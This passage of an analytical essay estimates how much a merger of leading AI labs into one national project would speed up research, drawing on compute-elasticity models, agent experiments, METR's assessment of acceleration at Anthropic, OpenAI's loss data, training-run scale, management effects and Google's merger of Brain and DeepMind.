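If research inputs outgrow P, the timing of a merger matters a great deal. Suppose P starts at four times the leading lab's inputs and doubles every year, while automation makes those inputs grow tenfold a year. Without merging, the leader would reach the cap after about ten months. If it merged at the start, with m at 2.5, it would get the full benefit for about three and a half months, after which the benefit would shrink, reaching zero at about ten months. This slightly understates the benefit, because better technology also raises P, and the merged project's head start would give it that technology sooner.

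Trammell thinks a shortage of raw inputs has usually been the tighter limit in the past, so a merger of today's labs might stay below the cap. A late merger is more likely to reach it. This weakens the case for the proportional rule, because the best argument for the rule holds only if the merger comes late.

His argument is less convincing about individual experiments. He writes that more compute allows more streams of experiments, but that only technological advances such as faster chips can shorten each stream. Large training runs now last far longer than their minimum duration, so adding chips could shorten many of them considerably. A lab that can't coordinate any more agents might still gain from a merger by using the new chips to finish its current runs sooner.

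### Shared context and shared blind spots

AI systems have some big advantages over human researchers in coordination. Trammell points out that new copies can start with the same knowledge and context as existing ones, without years of education, and can share code and experiment logs. He expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together productively.

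Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that one Einstein working alongside one Bohr might have developed quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that superhuman AI researchers would speed up progress by a factor of 7 through working faster, 3 through greater numbers and 2.5 through greater skill. Those factors multiply to about 52, but their final estimate is 26 because they guess that the loss of diversity would cut progress roughly in half.

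Shared mistakes also reduce what a merger adds. Suppose N copies each judge which experiment is most promising, and their errors have a correlation of c. Averaging their judgements is as accurate as averaging those of

N / (1 + (N−1)c)

independent researchers. If c is 0.1, 100 copies are worth 9.2 independent researchers and 250 copies are worth 9.7, a gain of only 5%. If c is 0.01, the same increase in copies takes the number from 50 to 72, a gain of 43%. The formula applies to judgement, not to all research. Two hundred and fifty copies can still run more experiments than 100, and the results can reveal mistakes that all of them share.

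A merger might reduce the correlation if the project also got the other labs' models, since models trained differently may have different blind spots. Trammell also expects AI teams to eventually become more diverse than human ones through fine-tuning and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its initial training.

### What tests of AI agents have measured

Researchers have begun to give AI agents real research problems and substantial compute. A popular problem is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps. They could change only the optimiser and a few related settings. They did about 10,000 runs, which used about 14,000 chip-hours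 on Nvidia H200s, and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

The agents beat human contestants who had already found many of the easier improvements, so a 2% improvement from 10,000 runs isn't necessarily a poor return to compute. The totals also don't show how much the agents would have achieved with half or twice as many chips, which we would need to know to estimate ε.

A larger experiment, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, compared 18 models on the same contest over 153 runs. Each run used eight H200s and lasted up to eight days. Because every run had the same number of chips, the comparison measures how good the models are as researchers, not how much more they achieve with more compute. Plotting an agent's progress over the eight days wouldn't isolate the effect of compute either, since an agent that has worked for longer has also learned from its earlier results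 and used up its easiest ideas.

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in capability. The tests so far can't settle that question because they hardly vary the number of agents. AgentRxiv, one of the few that vary it at all, compared one automated laboratory with three. Trammell proposes adding agents until most of the new ones duplicate existing work, then measuring how far that point shifts with better coordination tools. To predict the effect of a merger, researchers would also need to vary the number of agents and the compute for experiments separately.

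There is better evidence that AI labour speeds up a real lab. METR examined Anthropic's research for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

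If METR is right, compute was not the only limit on Anthropic's research, which counts against an elasticity of 1 today. If compute had been the only limit, extra labour would have helped only by making better use of the same chips. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so Anthropic may still be some way from the point where only more chips would help.

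### Faster-falling pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published data that seemed to show a much larger acceleration. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on text from OpenAI's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the figures for METR. The loss, expressed as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

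This doesn't mean that research went seven times as fast. A model's loss depends on both its training compute and its algorithms, so a larger training run can lower the loss without any new ideas. Even if better algorithms caused the whole drop, we couldn't tell from the loss figures whether those algorithms came from AI researchers, more experiments or ideas people had been working on for years.

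gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives an explanation that needs no automation at all. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, close to the bend in the curve, it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used chips it had already accumulated for several larger runs. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it.

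A rough calculation makes a catch-up of this kind plausible. If OpenAI's effective compute tripled every year before 2026, and each tripling lowered the loss by the same amount, a slope 7.1 times as steep would require effective compute to grow more than 2,000-fold a year. It seems more likely that progress before 2026 was unusually slow and that several years' gains then arrived together.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR researcher who thinks that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from gains in compute efficiency rather than more compute. That could be true at OpenAI, but efficiency gains could also come from the backlog of human research that gw describes. Anthropic has since published its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend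 on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A loss curve therefore misses a large part of what labs run experiments to improve.

To separate the effect of compute from that of automation, METR would need to know how much compute OpenAI used to train each model and to run experiments in the months before, and how much of the research AI did. A lab that doubled its experiment compute while its AI systems stayed the same would provide a much better test than any curve on which compute and automation rise together.

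## What else would a merged project gain or lose?

The formula speedup = m^ε covers only the gain from a larger experiment budget. A merger would also let the labs share their secrets and do a bigger training run than any of them could alone. But combining rival companies takes time, and the merged project may be run less well than the best of them was.

### Repeated work and pooled secrets

Rival labs repeat each other's work because they hide most of it. Suppose five labs each run 1,000 experiments a year, and 200 of them are the same at every lab. Together they run 5,000 experiments, but only 4,200 different ones. A merged project with a shared record could run 5,000 different ones, or 19% more. With an elasticity of 0.4, its research would go about 7% faster than if its teams had kept their results from each other. A forecaster shouldn't simply multiply m^ε by another 1.07, though, because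 economists' estimates of the parallelization exponent already include duplication between rivals.

A dispute in mathematics shows how rival efforts overlap. In September 2026, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity in finite time. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI began the effort on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars.

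Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had meanwhile solved a related problem about the Euler equations and were working on Navier–Stokes too. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said its model had solved the Euler problem with a completely different method. Whoever is right, two groups were working on the same problems. If Bubeck is right, some of the duplicated work was useful because it produced a second method.

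Merging labs wouldn't prevent all such overlap. In another case Scientific American describes, two teams submitted papers on the same day proving the same result in quantum cryptography. Both credited the core ideas to the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Teams in a merged project that all relied on one model could easily duplicate each other's work in the same way.

Pooling secrets brings a one-off gain, which depends on how much the labs' secrets differ. Suppose the leader and a rival have each found ten improvements, each of which makes training 10% more efficient. If eight of the ten are the same, the leader learns two new ones and becomes 1.2 times as efficient. For a lab whose algorithms improve threefold a year, that is about two months of progress. If all ten are different, the leader becomes 2.6 times as efficient and gains about ten months. The real gain could be smaller, because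 two labs may have fixed the same weakness in different ways.

A merger would also pool the labs' secrets, which may or may not help. Buck, a safety researcher, discusses two past examples in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* People at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which say how to divide compute between a model's size and its training text, before DeepMind published them. If the three had merged just before publication, they would have gained nothing from pooling that secret. But OpenAI had a method for training models to reason at length about ten months before it released the first such model, o1, in September 2024. A merger in early 2024 would have given other labs something they probably lacked. It would not have sped up OpenAI's own research, though, because a leading lab gains only from secrets that trailing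 labs hold.

Most secrets don't seem to last long. Epoch AI reports that several labs released reasoning models within months of o1, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The developers of these models may be further behind on methods, since they often train on the output of closed models. Buck guesses that a job inside a frontier lab gives someone about as much information useful for AI safety as seeing 2.5 months into the future would, but considers algorithms the least important part of that information.

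*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the benchmark scores of 809 models with their training compute and found larger differences between companies. It estimates that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft 60 times as much. Some companies may therefore have very valuable secrets to share, but the largest advantages were among smaller models. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The estimates also include any consistent advantage a company has, such as good engineers and carefully chosen data, which other labs can't copy as easily as an algorithm.

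Pooling secrets could become more valuable later. Buck expects gossip to decrease and releases to slow during an intelligence explosion, which would leave labs with more secrets to share in a merger. But if one lab had pulled far ahead by then, it would have little to learn from the others.

### A larger training run

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a national project could train a model with 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. This is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute and 500 times that of the largest model then known. They calculated it in two ways:

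- Spending $244 billion a year, the share of US output that NASA received at the peak of the Apollo programme, would buy enough chips over three years for a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10^29 operations.
- Extrapolating Nvidia's sales to American companies gives about 27 million H100e, enough for roughly 3 × 10^29.

The two results are close because American companies were already on course to spend about as much as the imagined Apollo-sized budget. The project would therefore need little new money and would mostly redirect chips that several companies would have bought anyway.

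Berg and Ho think such a project would put training runs about two years ahead of the trend. If runs grow fourfold a year, that is a factor of 16. Merging compute provides a factor of 4–5, or about one year of growth, if the project gives its largest run the same share of its chips as labs do now. Most of the remaining factor of 3–4 would have to come from giving that run a much larger share. This would leave few chips for experiments or customers for 100 days, so the full 10,000-fold run would slow down research while it lasted.

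By 2026, the estimate of 27 million chips looked low. Epoch AI reported in May that the world's capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of US output, compared with 0.8% for Apollo. Companies had bought about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of global AI compute, or about 14 million H100e. If their holdings kept tripling each year, as the world total did in 2025, they passed 27 million in the second half of 2026, more than a year ahead of Berg and Ho's date.

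Publicly known training runs have grown much less. The largest with a known size is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, but most leading labs don't disclose theirs, so the true record is probably higher. Using Berg and Ho's assumptions about efficiency, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have done 24 times as many operations as Grok 4's run in 100 days. All five labs' chips together could have done about 4 × 10^28, or 2,000 times GPT-4's training compute.

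So the leader already has enough chips for a somewhat larger run. A lab that uses 5% of its compute for final runs could make them 3.5 times as large by raising that share to 17.5%, taking compute from experiments or customers. A merger would allow the larger run without taking compute from either. The only runs that separate labs couldn't do are those that need more compute than any one lab has.

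### Scattered sites, mixed chips and slow construction

No single data centre could host the national run. Epoch AI puts the largest at about 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026 and projects 3.5 million for late 2027, compared with the 27 million in the estimate. Berg and Ho's run would also need 7.4 gigawatts, while the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had about 1.0 gigawatts in November.

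The project would have to link many sites. Each site could train a copy of the model on its own part of every batch, then exchange the resulting adjustments with the others. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* judges this technically feasible for a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites, joined by 4,800 km of fibre. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel that far, which matters little if each training step takes several seconds. Labs have some experience with training across many sites, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives GPT-4.5 as an example. But the 23-site plan assumes new data centres and a network designed for the purpose, while a merged project would inherit sites that rival companies chose for their own reasons.

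Combining different kinds of chips may be a bigger obstacle. According to Epoch AI, Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, and its own TPU chips account for almost 4 million of that total. Anthropic uses TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia chips. Software tuned for one kind of chip needs substantial work before it runs well on another, and when a single run combines several kinds, the slower chips can hold up the rest.

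If the merged project could use only Nvidia chips for its largest run, and OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI used only Nvidia chips, those three labs would have contributed about 3.4 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is 1.9 times OpenAI's own total, compared with 3.5 times for all five labs' chips. Anthropic's Nvidia chips would add some more. The restriction would affect experiments much less, because most of them fit on one kind of chip at one site.

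Larger chip orders take longer to arrive. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. Buying chips takes about six months, building a very large data centre or power plant takes two to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. A merged project would get its rivals' existing chips without this wait, but would still have to wait for the new ones it needs to keep its proportional lead in compute. With 3.5 times the leading lab's compute, it would face lead times six or seven months longer by Epoch's estimate, unless it could take over its former rivals' orders. Emergency powers might shorten the wait.

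Labs can also get each other's chips without merging, which spares them from having to combine their staff or code. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100e, a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

### Management, rivalry and independent bets

In an analysis for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson warn that, besides adding bureaucracy and reducing innovation, a merger might provoke China to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of new chips. They don't estimate the size of any of these effects. Their best guess is that a single project would be bad overall, but mainly because it would concentrate power.

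One critic thought the analysis still underestimated the importance of management. An AI project's pace depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, promotion, debugging and which ideas to pursue, and a badly run organisation with ten times the budget might achieve less than a well-run one. When several companies compete, the best-run one can take the lead. A single project would probably be managed less well than the best of several because it lacks this selection. Someone defending the analysis tentatively agreed that a merger was more likely to slow research than speed it up, but said a large enough increase in compute could change the answer.

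A rough calculation shows that the objection could be decisive. Suppose differences in management make labs' research speeds vary by about 30% around the typical lab. The best of five labs would then be, on average, about 1.4 times as fast as a typical one. A merged project with typical management would lose that advantage, almost exactly cancelling the 1.44-fold speedup calculated earlier for m = 2.5. If merging instead gave a 2.5-fold speedup, much of it would remain. The loss would be smaller if the leading lab's managers stayed in charge, although they would be running a much larger organisation, probably under government supervision.

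Separate labs also choose separately which ideas to pursue. If each lab's leaders have a 20% chance of backing an unpopular idea, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of five labs tries it is 67%, compared with 20% for a merged project with one set of leaders. The merged project could fund ideas its leaders doubt, as the Manhattan Project did when it pursued several ways of enriching uranium at once. It would have more money for this than any single lab, but managers under pressure to beat China might prefer to put everything into the most promising approach.

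Competition can also make labs work harder. OpenAI tried a new model on the Millennium Prize problems because of rumours that others had succeeded, and announced its proof a week later. Without rivals, it might have waited. Hadshar and Davidson point out that teams inside one project can still race each other, and an American project would still have Chinese competitors.

Some researchers would leave rather than work for a former rival or the government. In the formula from earlier, with compute and researchers equally important and σ at 1, a merger that brings 2.5 times the chips and no new staff raises research effort by a factor of 1.58. If a fifth of the leader's researchers quit, the factor drops to 1.41. Assuming all researchers are equally good, 60% of them would have to quit to cancel the gain. Losing a few of the people who choose the most important experiments could do far more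 damage than losing the same number of average researchers.

### What happened when Google merged its labs

Google's merger of its two main AI groups in April 2023 is the closest precedent. According to Fortune (2023), London-based DeepMind had built AlphaGo and AlphaFold, while Google Research, which included the Brain team in California, had invented the transformer. Gizmodo reported that Demis Hassabis, who became head of the combined group, told staff the move would give them more computing power. *Google DeepMind After the Merger* (2026), a blog post, says the two groups had duplicated work and competed for compute.

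Brain and DeepMind also worked very differently. A former engineer quoted in *Google: LLM Frontier Over AGI Dreams*, a newsletter post, recalled that Brain's leader let people do their own thing, while DeepMind "felt like an army". The engineer also said that after the merger "purpose was back". The merged group released its first Gemini models in December 2023, eight months after the announcement, so the merger can't have stopped work for long.

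About a year after the merger, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in *Building for our AI future* that it had "helped accelerate our Gemini models". But Google offered no comparison with what the two groups would have done separately, and the success of ChatGPT gave both a strong reason to speed up anyway.

The reorganisation took much longer than eight months. A year after the merger, Google was still moving teams that built AI models into Google DeepMind, as PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products* reports. It later moved the developers of AI Studio and the Gemini API there too, according to Digital Watch's *AI teams merged into Google's DeepMind for faster progress*.

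Merging rival companies would probably be harder than merging Brain and DeepMind, which already had the same owner and access to the same kinds of chips, and didn't have to negotiate over shares or trade secrets. Google also faced more outside competition after its merger than before, whereas a national merger would remove most of the leader's competitors. Google's experience shows that two large AI groups can combine and keep producing good models, but it is weak evidence of how much faster a national project would go.

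### How long a pause can a merger afford?

While staff learn new systems and engineers move code between clusters, research may slow down or stop. Whether the merger pays off then depends on how much work remains. Let T be the number of months the leader would need to reach some milestone alone, d the length of the halt in months, and s the research speedup afterwards. The merged project finishes in d + T/s months, so it gets there sooner only if

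T > d × s/(s − 1)

If the halt lasts three months and the speedup s is 1.44, the merged project starts three months behind where the leader would have been. It then gains 0.44 months on the leader's old pace every month, so it needs 6.8 months to catch up. The merger therefore saves time only if more than 9.8 months of work remain at the leader's old pace. With s at 2.5, that threshold falls to five months. The table also includes 1.26, the speedup at m = 2.5 with an elasticity of 0.25.

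| Speedup | Break-even, 1-month halt | 3-month halt | 6-month halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | 4.8 months | 14.5 months | 29 months |
| 1.44 | 3.3 months | 9.8 months | 20 months |
| 2.5 | 1.7 months | 5 months | 10 months |

If 12 months of work remain and the halt lasts three months, a speedup of 1.44 brings the milestone forward by less than three weeks, and a speedup of 2.5 by just over four months. The proportional rule therefore makes a merger look worthwhile in many cases where a lower elasticity makes it look risky.

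These figures assume a constant speedup. If ideas get harder to find and compute quadruples every year, the three-month break-even points change only slightly, to about 8.6 and 4.5 months. A project that has fallen behind has easier ideas left to find, which helps it catch up.

One-off gains matter more. If pooling secrets saves two months of the leader's work as soon as research resumes after a three-month halt, the break-even point at a speedup of 1.44 falls from 9.8 months to 5.3. A training run 2.5 times as large raises capability by about as much as four months of progress, so it could make up for the halt even if research went no faster. But the project would first have to connect the clusters and finish the run, which could take months.

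A merged project could also avoid a complete halt by letting the leader's research continue and adding the other labs' chips later. Suppose this takes six months, during which integration uses up a tenth of the leader's research effort and the new chips contribute nothing. With a speedup of 1.44, the merger breaks even after 7.4 months, sooner than with a three-month halt. With a speedup of 2.5, it breaks even after 6.4 months, compared with five for the three-month halt, because the project loses more potential research in each month without the extra chips. A project that expects to gain less from its rivals' compute should therefore be more careful not to interrupt the research already under way.
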